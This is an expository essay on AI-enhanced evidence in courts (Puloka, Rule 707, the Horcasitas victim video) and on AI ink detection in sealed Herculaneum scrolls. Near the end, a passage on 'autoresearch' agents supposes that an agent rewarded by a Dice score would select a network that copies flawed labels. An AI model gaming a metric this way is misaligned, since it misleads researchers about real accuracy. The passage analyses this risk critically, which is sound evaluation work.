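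Someone then used AI to enhance a blurry frame from one of the videos. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that the general shapes matched the real footage, but a boot had become something like a rock and a kneeling agent's head was missing. In *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, PolitiFact's Briceño (2026) detected in the image the invisible watermark that Google adds to images made or edited with its AI model Gemini.

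Some viewers took the object in Pretti's right hand for a weapon, according to *‘Misrepresent Reality’: AI-Altered Shooting Image Surfaces In US Senate* (2026), an AFP report published by Channels Television. Senator Dick Durbin also trusted the image, displaying it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. His office later said that staff had not realised it was altered.

The missing head is a Type I hallucination, which anyone could have spotted from the image alone, although Durbin's staff did not. The apparent gun is closer to Type II, because a man struggling with armed agents could plausibly be holding one, and only the real footage showed that he wasn't. A better program would probably have kept the head, and viewers would then have had less reason to doubt the gun.

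The software was only one cause of the mistake. Officials had already said that Pretti approached agents with a gun, so some viewers expected to see one. Gemini is also a general image generator that can redraw a whole scene, so its errors don't show how often Topaz Video AI makes them. The episode is still good evidence against assuming that people will discount a sharp picture because a blurry original exists.

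Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) found that AI had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks to an "enhanced" video of the same event. A caption described the clip as showing Pretti's gun going off in an agent's hand and startling the others into firing. The Associated Press had found that the real videos do not clearly show who fired first, so the added flash was false evidence on a key point.

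### After the ruling

*Puloka* is a trial court's decision and does not bind other courts. Resch reported in the January 2026 issue of *Criminal Legal News* that no appellate court had reversed it and that no published American decision had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence. Newman's *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but thought courts might accept similar technology as it improves. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025) reports that more than 80% of American court cases depend to some degree on video, but courts lack clear guidelines for using it.

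Other recent decisions concern different problems. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the use of a video because the defendant had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated it. In *Puloka*, both sides agreed that software had changed the footage but disagreed about whether that mattered. Neither the Arizona appeal over an AI-generated victim video nor the proposed federal Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence is specifically about enhanced footage.

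Rules of evidence also apply only to what lawyers bring to court. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, Resch warns that police could use AI to "read" a blurred number plate, find a suspect and leave the enhancement out of their report. An enhanced plate can be a legitimate lead if investigators then look for independent evidence, but a little corroboration may not be enough. Suppose 50 registered plates fit the blur equally well and the software in effect picks one at random. Police find that the car with that plate is the right make and colour, as one car in 20 would be. This raises the odds that they have the right car from 1:49 to 20:49, a probability of about 29%.

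## American rules on AI output offered as evidence

Puloka's lawyers called a witness to explain their enhanced video, so the prosecution could question him about the software. In a federal court, a party might avoid such questions by offering an AI system's output without an expert. The federal courts' advisory committee on evidence, a panel of mostly judges and lawyers, has been studying AI evidence since 2023 and has drafted a rule to close this gap.

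### A way around Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party calling an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. If the expert used an AI system to reach a conclusion, the judge examines that use too.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains in its May 2026 report that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. For example, a witness might merely have "pressed the button" on facial recognition software and reported the match it returned for a photograph. A party might also use Rule 902(13), which lets a party prove with a written certificate that computer output is authentic. Authenticity here means only that the output came from the system. A certificate can truthfully confirm that the software returned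 a certain name, even if the name belongs to the wrong person.

The rule against hearsay probably does not help either. It exists largely because a lawyer can't cross-examine someone who spoke outside court, and the committee reasons that cross-examination is no remedy for an AI process. A lawyer could type questions into a chatbot, but the reliability of its answers would also be uncertain.

The committee proposed a new Rule 707. If a party offered machine output without an expert, and the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony, the output would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements. The committee decided against amending Rule 702 itself, which covers every kind of expert and had changed as recently as 2023.

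### From publication to a possible shelf

The draft went out for public comment in August 2025. The agenda papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) record two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Commenters disagreed even about whether there was a problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few commenters saw nothing to fix yet. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. That could happen if lawyers read a rule about AI output offered without an expert as permission not to call one.

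Most commenters also found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Read literally, it covers the display on a digital scale.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for the time being. It rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" only and to require reasonable notice to the other side. A party would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof. The new version would need another round of public comment, which the committee put off until technology experts had examined the draft at its autumn meeting.

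It is unclear whether the new draft would cover a video like Puloka's. The committee borrowed its definition of AI from a 2020 statute about systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Software that fills in missing pixels makes predictions, but a lawyer could argue that Congress did not mean predictions of that kind.

The legal website Lexvisio (2026) gave the date of the autumn meeting as 15 October. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the experts were to discuss whether the rule was needed, as well as how to write it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that concerns about the burden on litigators and the definition of AI have bogged down the judiciary's work on AI rules, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

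The experts were also due to consider a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings presented as genuine. Rule 707, by contrast, concerns output that everyone acknowledges came from AI. Under Rule 901(c), a party that suspected a fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee has held the draft back because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The day after the scheduled meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for American courts. The survey is weak evidence against that warning because a convincing fake may go unchallenged,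 just as a radiologist has no reason to question a scan from which a lesion has vanished.

### Test results or an expert

Some commenters wanted to admit AI output only if an expert explained the system. Others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough.

The best argument for relying on tests is that knowing how a system works does not show how often it is wrong. An engineer could describe every layer of an MRI reconstruction network without being able to say how many lesions it erases. Researchers measure that by running the network on scans whose contents they already know. A fluent expert can also make a bad system sound reasonable. Experts are expensive, so a strict requirement to provide one could prevent a defendant with little money from using a well-tested tool.

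A test result is an average, so somebody has to establish whether it applies to the case. Suppose a company tests its facial recognition software on 900 clear photographs and 100 dim ones. The software gets 9 clear ones and 21 dim ones wrong, an overall error rate of 3%. If the photograph in the case is dim, the relevant rate is 21%. In court, a lawyer can ask an expert about this difference, who chose the test photographs, and whether the company has changed the software since the test. A written study may not answer those questions.

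The revised draft mostly favors expert testimony, although the committee's explanatory note would allow "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low error rate to replace an expert in rare cases. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But the party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors.

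For a large neural network, the expert's main job would be to present test results, which narrows the dispute considerably. (Such systems are hard to explain because training determines millions or billions of numbers, none of which a person chose individually. This is a better explanation than the note's, which is that the machine "has developed the ability to program itself".) Tests supply most of the evidence that an opaque system is reliable, and the expert is valuable chiefly for answering the other side's questions about them. For that reason, the committee's presumption in favour of an expert seems right, at least until courts have more experience of reading such test results.

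The note also lists what a judge should look for. The training data should represent the population in the case, and the tests should resemble its circumstances. People independent of the developer should have evaluated the system, and the opponent should have access to it, perhaps through a research licence. Similarity matters because, in the CT studies, good results on a phantom did not guarantee that radiologists would find more lesions in patients. Test size also matters, because a small test can easily miss rare errors.

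A few commenters suggested that AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make an expert unnecessary. In tests by Thong and colleagues, the most accurate image restoration method badly understated its uncertainty, which is a reason for caution. A system's estimate of its own reliability needs testing against known answers, like any other output.

### The AI-made victim in State v. Horcasitas

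In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother spoke to the court about forgiveness, using words she had written.

No camera or microphone had recorded what Pelkey thought about his own death, so the speech had nothing to reconstruct and the script could not be checked against anything. The family's picture of him and profile of his voice determined roughly how the figure looked and sounded, but they would have worked equally well if Wales had written a demand for the longest possible sentence. In *Puloka*, by contrast, a phone had filmed a real event, and part of the enhanced video came from that recording.

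The judge, Todd Lang, knew he was watching AI. "I loved that AI," he said, and he called the forgiveness genuine. He imposed 10.5 years, the most the law allowed in the circumstances. The prosecution had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated that sentence and ordered resentencing. Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so the three judges could intervene only for "fundamental error", and they found that relying on the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Prosecutors had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, it reflected what she believed he would have said, and it agreed with something he had written. The court replied that the video showed "the imaginings of the victim's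 sister" rather than actual events.

The judges compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier Arizona case, *State v. Rose*. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that the court had considered those photographs close to the limit of what is fair. The photographs at least recorded a real moment, whereas the AI video "crossed that line".

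The label failed because it disclosed the use of AI but did not fix the misattribution of opinions to Pelkey. At the start of the video, the figure said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", so nobody could mistake it for an old recording. But it then called itself "a true representation" of him and delivered his sister's opinions in the first person, in his voice. The court wrote that this "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and what he himself thought, and that "[n]o disclaimer could cure that error." Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, also describes the defect as one of attribution.

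There is a reasonable case for the video. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family argued that it was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos at sentencing hearings. Families have long shown judges photographs and home movies, hoping to move them, and Wales told Gault that it is hard to convey 37 years of a life in a two-hour hearing. The court did not object to emotion as such, and it held that the genuine footage of Pelkey in the video was permissible. It also left the conviction in place.

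Wales says she is prepared to read the same script aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge. Her reading would give the court the same information about her brother as the video did, but everyone would recognize the words as hers.

The video's effect on the judge is hard to establish. Balls and Strikes, a legal commentary site, argues that the show of forgiveness helped the family obtain the maximum sentence it wanted. It may have, but forgiveness is also a reason for leniency, and several relatives had asked for the maximum in their own statements. The appeal court said the record did not show exactly how the video affected the sentence, though there was "no question it played a role".

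Lang's remarks are better evidence of the video's effect on him than the number of years he imposed. He told the family that "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", which acknowledges that the view was theirs. Then he added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence," as though Pelkey had spoken. He slipped into treating the figure as a witness even though he was a professional judge, had been told about the AI, and partly recognised the family's role. Before the appeal, Maura Grossman, who studies AI in legal cases, told NPR in a story carried by The Public's Radio that the video's impact was more limited because a judge, not a jury, was watching. One case cannot disprove her general point, but this one gives little support to the idea that legal training is enough protection.

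### When the output itself cannot be checked

Suppose an AI system transcribes a muffled recording as "I shot him". The defence says the words were "I saw him". There is no better recording, and the speaker is dead.

If the judge excludes the transcript, it cannot mislead the jurors, but they also lose whatever help it offers. They will have to guess at the words in the muffled recording, and their guesses may be less accurate than the transcript. Exclusion is still attractive if the transcript would fix one interpretation in their minds before they listened.

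If the judge admits the transcript with expert testimony, the expert can tell the jury how the system works and how often it errs on similar recordings, but not whether this transcript is wrong. A ruling that the system is reliable doesn't establish that the transcript is right either, although jurors may think it does. The committee's note recommends telling jurors not to assume evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. The warning in *Horcasitas* did not prevent the error, but it came from the AI figure itself, and an instruction from a judge might carry more weight.

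Notice gives the other side time to test a transcript, though it doesn't by itself make the transcript more accurate. As with the staged scenes suggested for enhanced video, the defence could record actors saying each phrase, muffle the recordings in the same way and count how often the software wrote "I shot him" for each. A judge and jury could use those counts even though nobody would ever learn what the speaker said. The defence would need access to the same version of the software and enough money to run the test.

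It would also need the original recording. If a system kept only its transcript, the jury could not listen to the recording and the defence could not match the muffling. This is a good reason for the committee's advice that judges ask what records a system keeps and deletes.

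## Reading the sealed Herculaneum scrolls

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a villa at Herculaneum and turned its library of papyrus scrolls into something like charcoal. Hundreds of them are still rolled up, and forcing one open can destroy it. Nobody can check a reconstructed text against another copy, because the works identified so far survive nowhere else. But the scrolls still exist, so people can scan them again with better equipment.

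Much of this work now goes through the Vesuvius Challenge, a donation-funded non-profit that started in 2023 as a prize competition. In June 2026 its researchers announced that they had read all the surviving writing in a sealed scroll with the inventory number PHerc. 1667. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes how they read it and how they tried to avoid inventing letters.

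### From a burnt roll to a column of Greek

The team builds a close-fitting nylon case for the scroll and mounts the encased scroll in the X-ray beam of the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility, a particle accelerator in Grenoble. As in hospital CT, a computer turns the X-ray readings into a three-dimensional image. The image consists of *voxels*, or three-dimensional pixels, each 2.4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. The image of one scroll takes up about 20 terabytes.

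In cross-section, the papyrus looks like a tightly wound spiral, crushed and torn in places. A neural network marks the voxels that probably belong to the written side of the sheet, and software fits a mesh to them. Annotators correct the mesh by hand wherever it leaves the sheet. For PHerc. 1667, this took about 25 hours per turn of the spiral, or roughly 775 hours for 31 turns.

Software then flattens the mesh, stretching it as little as possible. At each point on the flat sheet, it takes 65 samples from the scan, from 77 micrometres on one side of the surface to 77 micrometres on the other. Each point stays linked to its position in the original scan, so anyone who doubts a stroke can check the raw data at that spot.

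A second network processes small blocks of the flattened scan and estimates where there is ink. Papyrologists read the resulting image alongside the flattened scan.

### Carbon ink on carbonised papyrus

X-ray images usually distinguish two materials by how much of the beam each absorbs. Most of the scribes' ink was carbon, and the eruption turned the papyrus into carbon too, so the ink in a scan is often neither brighter nor darker than the papyrus, as Vesuvius Challenge's *2026 open problems* explains. The remaining clues are slight differences in texture, shape and how the material bends X-rays. Some inks also contain a little metal.

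In *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri*, Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues (2026) measured the relief of 16 letters on opened fragments with an optical instrument and trained a network to find the ink from height alone. They scored it with the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the area where predicted and true ink overlap, divided by the sum of the predicted and true areas, so a perfect match scores 1. The median score was 0.89 with measurements 0.34 micrometres apart, 0.52 at 2.04 micrometres, which is close to the spacing of the scroll scans, and 0.47 at 10.88 micrometres. If ink covered 30% of an image, a network that marked every point as ink would score 0.46, so the scores at coarse spacing may reflect very little real detection. Readings from 2.4-micrometre scans probably depend on more than relief.

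This step also lacks the data consistency check available in MRI, because nobody has a reliable forward model of how a pen stroke should look after carbonisation and burial.

### What the network is not allowed to learn

To train the ink network, the team needed X-ray images of papyrus with ink in known positions. They used three fragments from scrolls that people had tried to open in earlier centuries. Carbon ink shows clearly in infrared photographs of the exposed writing, so the team aligned each photograph with an X-ray scan of the same fragment to label the ink. These labels come from direct observation, but a photograph taken from above does not show how deep the ink lies. A network trained on the fragments detected the first traces of ink in PHerc. 1667 before anyone had labelled ink in that scroll.

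The network receives only a square about 0.6 millimetres wide at a time, which covers a sixth of the area that each letter occupied in the relief study, where letter areas were about 1.5 millimetres wide. It isn't trained on letters, words or transcriptions either. Because it has no information about the neighbouring letters, it can't replace a faint smudge with the Greek word that usually comes next, as a language model might.

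Even with a window of 0.6 millimetres, a network can learn that ink comes in strokes of a certain width, and it may then invent ink to fill a gap in one. A single stroke can change a letter, as it did in another scroll, PHerc. 306B. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) reports that the Challenge received 25 submissions for the scroll. For almost a month, papyrologists could read the letters τοδιαυτο in several of them but could not agree on whether a mu or a nu came next. Then Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill submitted a clearer image with a diagonal stroke that turned the doubtful letter into two, alpha and iota. The phrase became "that which is in itself desirable", which has parallels in Aristotle and other philosophers.

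The new reading is probably right, since the same stroke appears in the alpha a few letters earlier. But the prize required ten readable letters, and several other entries had only seven, eight or nine. Choosing the first image to reach ten favours clear images, but also artefacts that happen to look like writing, so the decisive stroke is worth checking closely in the raw scan.

For PHerc. 1667, the papyrologists accepted a reading on three conditions:

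1. The traced surface fitted tightly to the papyrus layer in the scan.
2. The letter shapes stayed the same when the team repeated the rendering or ran the ink network again.
3. Papyrologists endorsed the reading independently or reached a consensus on it.

Repeating the run removes random errors, but the same network is likely to mistake the same crack for a stroke every time. The rule accepts either independent endorsement or consensus, but independent endorsement is stronger evidence because people who discuss a doubtful letter can persuade each other to accept it.

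### What they read in PHerc. 1667

The scan yielded 1,231 square centimetres of unwrapped papyrus. Nine papyrologists found about 860 square centimetres of preserved writing surface on it, containing the lower parts of 22 columns or their equivalents, each up to 12 lines long. They could not securely decipher the ink on 33 square centimetres, just under 4% of the writing surface. In the transcription, dots mark uncertain letters and square brackets enclose restored ones.

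The text is about ethics and discusses impulses, wisdom and what humans lack compared with some more complete state. It names Aristocreon, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC. Its title has not been found.

Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) describes the scroll as read "from beginning to end". Angelotti and colleagues use "complete" more narrowly, to mean that they examined all the surviving writing surface. Earlier attempts to open the scroll had reduced it from 14 grams to about 6, and the remaining core is 8 centimetres high, compared with 19 to 24 for a full roll. The transcription gives only "traces" for the first four columns.

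Several consecutive lines of Greek that make sense together are good evidence of real ink. A network that sees less than a whole letter at a time and mistakes cracks for strokes would be very unlikely to produce an argument about wisdom. The evidence is weaker for short or damaged passages, because the human readers also choose among possible letters. If each of ten letters could be one of two, there are 1,024 possible strings, and one of them might well contain a Greek word.

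### Letters reported in 2015 and 2016

Researchers had reported letters from inside sealed scrolls before. One team scanned a roll and a fragment belonging to the Institut de France in 2013 and published the results in 2015. Another team scanned two scrolls from the National Library of Naples, PHerc. 375 and PHerc. 495, at the Grenoble synchrotron and published portions of Greek text in 2016. In a follow-up, *Investigating Herculaneum papyri*, Bukreeva, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2017) presented passages of up to fourteen lines from the same two scrolls, with a few tentative words such as ἀκοήν, "hearing".

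They warned that folds, holes, tears and grains of sand could "imitate" text, and said that any reconstruction of one ten-line passage would be haphazard. Their pixels were 47 micrometres wide, and a cube of that width has about 7,500 times the volume of a voxel in the 2026 scans. The papyrus fibres also formed a pattern that repeated every 1 to 1.5 millimetres, roughly the width of a letter, so it could easily suggest neat rows of letter-sized shapes.

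Later scholars seem to have passed over these readings instead of refuting them letter by letter. Angelotti and colleagues cite the 2015 and 2016 work for its imaging methods and describe earlier readings from sealed scrolls as "localized". Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) credits the contestant Casey Handmer with the first discovery of ink and of a letter in an unopened scroll, which implies that the organisers did not accept the earlier letters. Scanning the same parts of PHerc. 375 and PHerc. 495 at 2.4 micrometres would be the obvious way to find out who was right.

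### "Purple", and then fifteen columns

In 2023, Handmer spent hours looking at flattened scans of PHerc. Paris. 4, a scroll in Paris, and noticed a cracked texture in the shape of a letter. Luke Farritor, a student, labelled more of this "crackle" and trained a network on it. The network found further examples, which he added to its training data. Eventually the word πορφυρας, "purple", appeared. A panel of papyrologists independently marked the same 13 letters, with varying confidence.

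Youssef Nader, another contestant, started from a network that had learned to find ink on opened fragments, and did not use crackle. He found the same word, more clearly. The Vesuvius Challenge calls this an independent discovery, but reports that Nader had seen Farritor's early results and chosen the same area because of them. Nader then labelled what looked like letter shapes, retrained the network and repeated the process, eventually dropping the fragment labels. The two networks' agreement is valuable because they began with different evidence about ink, but it is weaker evidence than two blind discoveries would be, because Nader may have known which letters to expect when he drew the labels.

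Farritor and Nader joined Julian Schilliger to win the 2023 Grand Prize, recovering 15 columns of text with more than 2,000 characters from about 5% of the scroll. The Vesuvius Challenge (2024) gave several reasons for trusting the images. The results from three networks with different designs supported each other. Other teams, using their own networks and labels, produced very similar images of the same area. Reviewers reran the winning code, and papyrologists read the submissions without knowing who had made them. The window was again small, at 64 pixels or about half a millimetre.

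One of Nader's earlier images had shown four and a half columns separated by margins, and this layout is also good evidence that the ink is real. A network that processes half a millimetre of papyrus has no information about where a margin should be, so if it were producing strokes at random, some would land between the columns. Counting the ink that a network predicts in unlabelled margins would give a rough false-alarm rate.

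But the teams all used the same scan and flattened sheets that the organisers had supplied. If one network classified a crack as ink, the others could too, and if the organisers had traced the wrong layer, every team would have read it. Agreement among the networks could not rule out either error, so the best available test was a new measurement.

### A finer scan of the same scroll

The 2023 readings came from a scan made at a particle accelerator near Oxford, with voxels 7.91 micrometres wide. The new scan in Grenoble has about 36 times as many voxels in the same volume. In PHerc. Paris. 4, this was enough to make the ink visible to the naked eye as bright deposits, several voxels across, on the papyrus. When Angelotti and colleagues flattened the same region, the deposits lined up with the text the 2023 model had found.

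This is the strongest check in the project because the 2023 network could not have influenced the new X-ray readings, and anyone can look at the deposits in the scan without relying on a network. The check supports the organisers' earlier reasoning and shows that repeated labelling can lead to real text.

The coloured ink maps that accompany the scan are weaker evidence than the bright deposits. To make them, the team trained another network, starting partly from labels that people had drawn with the help of earlier ink models. An expert also selected 256 examples of visible ink, and the software looked for similar places. Some of the agreement between these maps and the 2023 image could therefore be shared error. The comparison also shows matching pictures without counting how many letters agreed, disagreed or appeared for the first time, so it confirms the text in general but gives no error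 rate.

It also does not directly confirm the results for PHerc. 1667, whose ink is too faint to separate from the papyrus in this way. That requires inferring that a method that worked on one scroll also works on another. Scrolls differ in their ink and damage, and in the relief study, the median Dice scores for papyri that the network had not trained on were 0.82, 0.76 and 0.48. A scroll with visible ink is also likely to be easier for the method.

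The team scanned part of PHerc. 1667 again with pixels of 1.1 micrometres and could then read passages that had been illegible. Papyrologists could use the new scan for a more direct test by transcribing the 2.4-micrometre image of that part first, then the finer one, and counting the letters they had to change. A test on another scroll suggests that the changes might be substantial. Vesuvius Challenge's *Multiple scrolls now show Greek letters* describes a tau in PHerc. 139 that is clear in a scan at about 2 micrometres but only a scatter of spots at 9 micrometres.

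### When a network trains on its own predictions

For PHerc. 1667, the team started with fragment labels. They then ran the network on the scroll, had an expert refine its predictions, and used the refined predictions as pseudo-labels to train the next version. They did this five times, using three columns.

Suppose the first network gives a crack a 60% chance of being ink, and the expert accepts it as ink. The next network trains on that crack as an example of ink and gives similar cracks an 80% chance. The network is now more confident without any new evidence, and the expert is more likely to accept the next crack. The team tried to limit this by labelling conservatively and by softening the labels so that the network would not treat them as certain. Only three columns supplied pseudo-labels, so in most of the scroll the network had no label to copy. It could still have learned to mistake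 other features for ink in those three columns and repeated the error elsewhere.

To see whether the rounds helped, the team trained matched networks on successive sets of labels from one stretch of papyrus and applied them to a column held out of training. More text became visible with each set. But the held-out column had no reference labels, and the team judged the results by eye. Text could look clearer because a network finds more real ink or because it fills gaps more freely, and people may not be able to tell the difference by looking.

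*Label the Invisible*, by a German team of Duiunova, Halchynska and colleagues, describes the same process in more detail. The team worked on PHerc. 172 and increased the number of identifiable letters from 169 to 368 over three rounds of retraining. Of the 199 additional letters, 113 came from seven stretches of papyrus that had no labels at the start. The 88 letters that appeared in those stretches after the first round are the most persuasive, because the network had never trained on labels there.

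The letter count is a doubtful measure, since a convincing false letter raises it as much as a real one. The stretch of papyrus the team held out for validation also overlapped substantially with one the network trained on, so it was not really new to the network.

They also tried completing partly visible letters in the labels, recognising that this might teach the network to "hallucinate ink". After one noisy round, they went back to labelling only visible traces, but they still chose traces that matched expected Greek letter shapes. The labeller's knowledge of Greek can therefore influence the network through the labels, even if the network's window is too small to hold a letter. This influence is limited to the shapes of strokes, but it is a reason to be careful with the claim that such networks contain no knowledge of writing.

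Retraining can also correct mistakes. In one place the reading changed from ΛΟΠΧ to ΛΟΤΟC. Some letters disappeared when a later network no longer supported them. These changes are encouraging, because a process that only confirmed early guesses would rarely remove letters, but they don't establish that the later readings are true.

### Real ink in the wrong place

A reconstructed text can be wrong even if the ink network identifies every stroke correctly. In a compressed part of a scroll, neighbouring layers touch, and the mesh may slip from one to the next. Angelotti and colleagues call this a *sheet switch*. Suppose one layer has the words "wisdom is complete" and the layer behind it has "pleasure is lacking". A mesh that slips halfway along the line could give "wisdom is lacking". No scribe wrote that sentence, but every letter in it would be genuine, and a finer scan would confirm the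 ink.

Most slips would probably produce nonsense that a papyrologist would notice, because the letters rarely line up to form plausible text. A slip is dangerous when a word or line happens to continue plausibly. Bad tracing can also create false ink, because the network may misclassify the texture of the papyrus as writing when the mesh cuts through the papyrus at the wrong depth.

The tracing network is far too unreliable to use unsupervised. Its Dice score for the written surface was 0.31 against surfaces that people had marked. Small errors lower the score sharply on a thin sheet, where being off by a voxel or two removes most of the overlap, but the team also reports that the network merges sheets and leaves holes in the most compressed regions. These errors are why the condition about a tight fit to the papyrus is so important, and why the 775 hours of manual work protect the text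 more than any setting of the ink network. That work depends on annotators following one layer correctly through thousands of cross-sections, and the team doesn't report how often two annotators would trace the same path.

### A blurred title

The team read the title "Philodemus, *On Gods*, Book 8" at the end of PHerc. 139. The ink here is much less clear than in PHerc. 1667. Angelotti and colleagues describe the predicted strokes as broad, rounded and broken, and treat them as an approximate guide to where the ink is.

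A title can be read from a less clear image than ordinary prose can. Philodemus is by far the most common author in the library, scholars already knew of his work *On Gods*, and titles follow a standard form. If only a few known titles could fit the visible letters, even a blurred image may be enough to choose between them. Phrases from elsewhere in the scroll, such as "without providence" and "invisible entities", also suit a book about gods.

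The book number is a single letter, an eta with a line over it, and the rest of the title can't confirm it because it would fit almost any number. The main new historical claim, that *On Gods* had at least eight books, depends entirely on that letter. The number is also on the same line as the title, whereas Herculaneum titles more often have it on a separate line, though the recently read title of PHerc. 172 has a similar layout. The readings of the author and title seem considerably more reliable than that of the number, and a sharper scan of the letter would be useful.

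### Nine readers, nine co-authors

The nine papyrologists who checked the transcription of PHerc. 1667 all appear to be authors of the paper. Its list of contributions includes exactly nine people with papyrological roles, and all nine give the Vesuvius Challenge as an affiliation. In papyrology, the people who first read a text usually publish it, and they have strong professional reasons not to print readings that colleagues will later overturn. But "independently endorsed" here means that members of the team worked separately, knowing how much depended on the scroll being readable.

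The team presented the transcription to outsiders at a conference in Naples in June 2026, and its notes credit other scholars with particular suggestions, such as Hammerstaedt's different reading of a damaged phrase in column 10. The scans, images and code are public, so other papyrologists can check the readings more thoroughly. The most useful review would give the images to readers who had not seen the published transcription and count how often they arrived at the same letters. These readers would also need the flattened scan, because they could repeat the network's mistakes if they read only its images.

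### AI agents and the score they improve

In 2026 Nader set up four AI agents to run experiments on ink detection around the clock. The agents change the networks' design and training, and the project scores the results by the Dice coefficient on validation data. Vesuvius Challenge's *We are cooking* reports that one agent almost doubled the score on PHerc. 1667 with a network trained only on PHerc. 139. The agents' work may already have contributed to published readings, since the settings for the images of several phrases from PHerc. 139 include a reference to an "autoresearch" recipe. The team says it used no AI to read, interpret or translate the Greek.

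The method is easier to see in a field with known answers. In *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation*, Lekavicius, Komurcu and colleagues (2026) had language models edit a program that finds solar panels in images. The system kept a change only if it raised the validation score. The score improved in all three campaigns, but the changes did not carry over to different hardware.

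A person can check a solar panel label by looking at the photograph, but nobody can check the labels for most of a sealed scroll this way, so a score on PHerc. 1667 presumably measures agreement with labels that people and earlier networks made together. Suppose the labels mark 100 patches as ink, of which 90 are real, and miss 10 other real patches. A network that finds exactly the 100 real patches has a Dice score of 0.9, while one that reproduces the labels, including their mistakes, scores 1. An agent rewarded for the score would select the second network.

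Training on one scroll and testing on another reduces this risk, because a network that has never trained on PHerc. 1667 is less likely to learn its labellers' mistakes. The near-doubling is therefore decent evidence that the network learned something general about ink. It may also have learned a mistake common to both scrolls, such as treating certain cracks as strokes. Almost doubling could mean going from 0.2 to 0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.8, which would leave very different amounts of error. Other validation sets are less demanding. According to *Native ink detection, measured and hardened*, a description of a volunteer-built model, the official validation areas for one set of scans lie within stretches of papyrus also used for training.

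Agents need at least some tests where the answer comes from outside the project's own models. These could use infrared photographs of fragments that nobody has used for training, or a manufactured scroll with text hidden inside it. Dopke and colleagues (2026), in *A model carbonized papyrus scroll opens a novel path*, report making such a scroll from modern papyrus, carbonising it, and reading its text from an X-ray scan. The ink contained lead, which shows up well in X-rays, so the result is weak evidence about reading carbon ink. A version with carbon ink and some blank sheets would be harder to read but more informative, because any letter that a network found on a blank sheet would be false.

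## Restoring lost words in ancient texts

Anyone who doubts the reading of a letter in a sealed Herculaneum scroll can check the scan for ink. No such check is possible where the papyrus has crumbled away or the corner of an inscribed stone has broken off. Editors have long filled these gaps from context, and neural networks have recently begun to do the same.

Suppose a receipt records a debt in drachmas, with a hole four letters wide where the number was. "Four", "five" and "nine" all fit. If the edge of the hole preserves the foot of an *r*, the editor is reading damaged writing, and the trace is good evidence for "four". If no ink survives, the editor is *restoring* the text. The width of the hole rules out "eleven" but can't distinguish between "four", "five" and "nine", which differ only in the null space. The choice then depends entirely on the prior, which might come from the sums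 in similar receipts.

### Dots and brackets

Editors mark this difference with the *Leiden conventions*, the system behind the dots and square brackets in the Herculaneum transcription. An invented line in English shows the main signs:

> Ḥeron paid [four] dr(achmas) to . . .ius [- - -]

| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ḥ | Traces survive that suit an H, but the editor is not sure of it |
| [four] | The writing is lost, and the editor has supplied the word |
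| dr(achmas) | The scribe wrote "dr", and the editor has spelled it out |
| . . . | Traces of three letters survive, but the editor can't identify them |
| [- - -] | An unknown amount of text is lost, and the editor proposes nothing |

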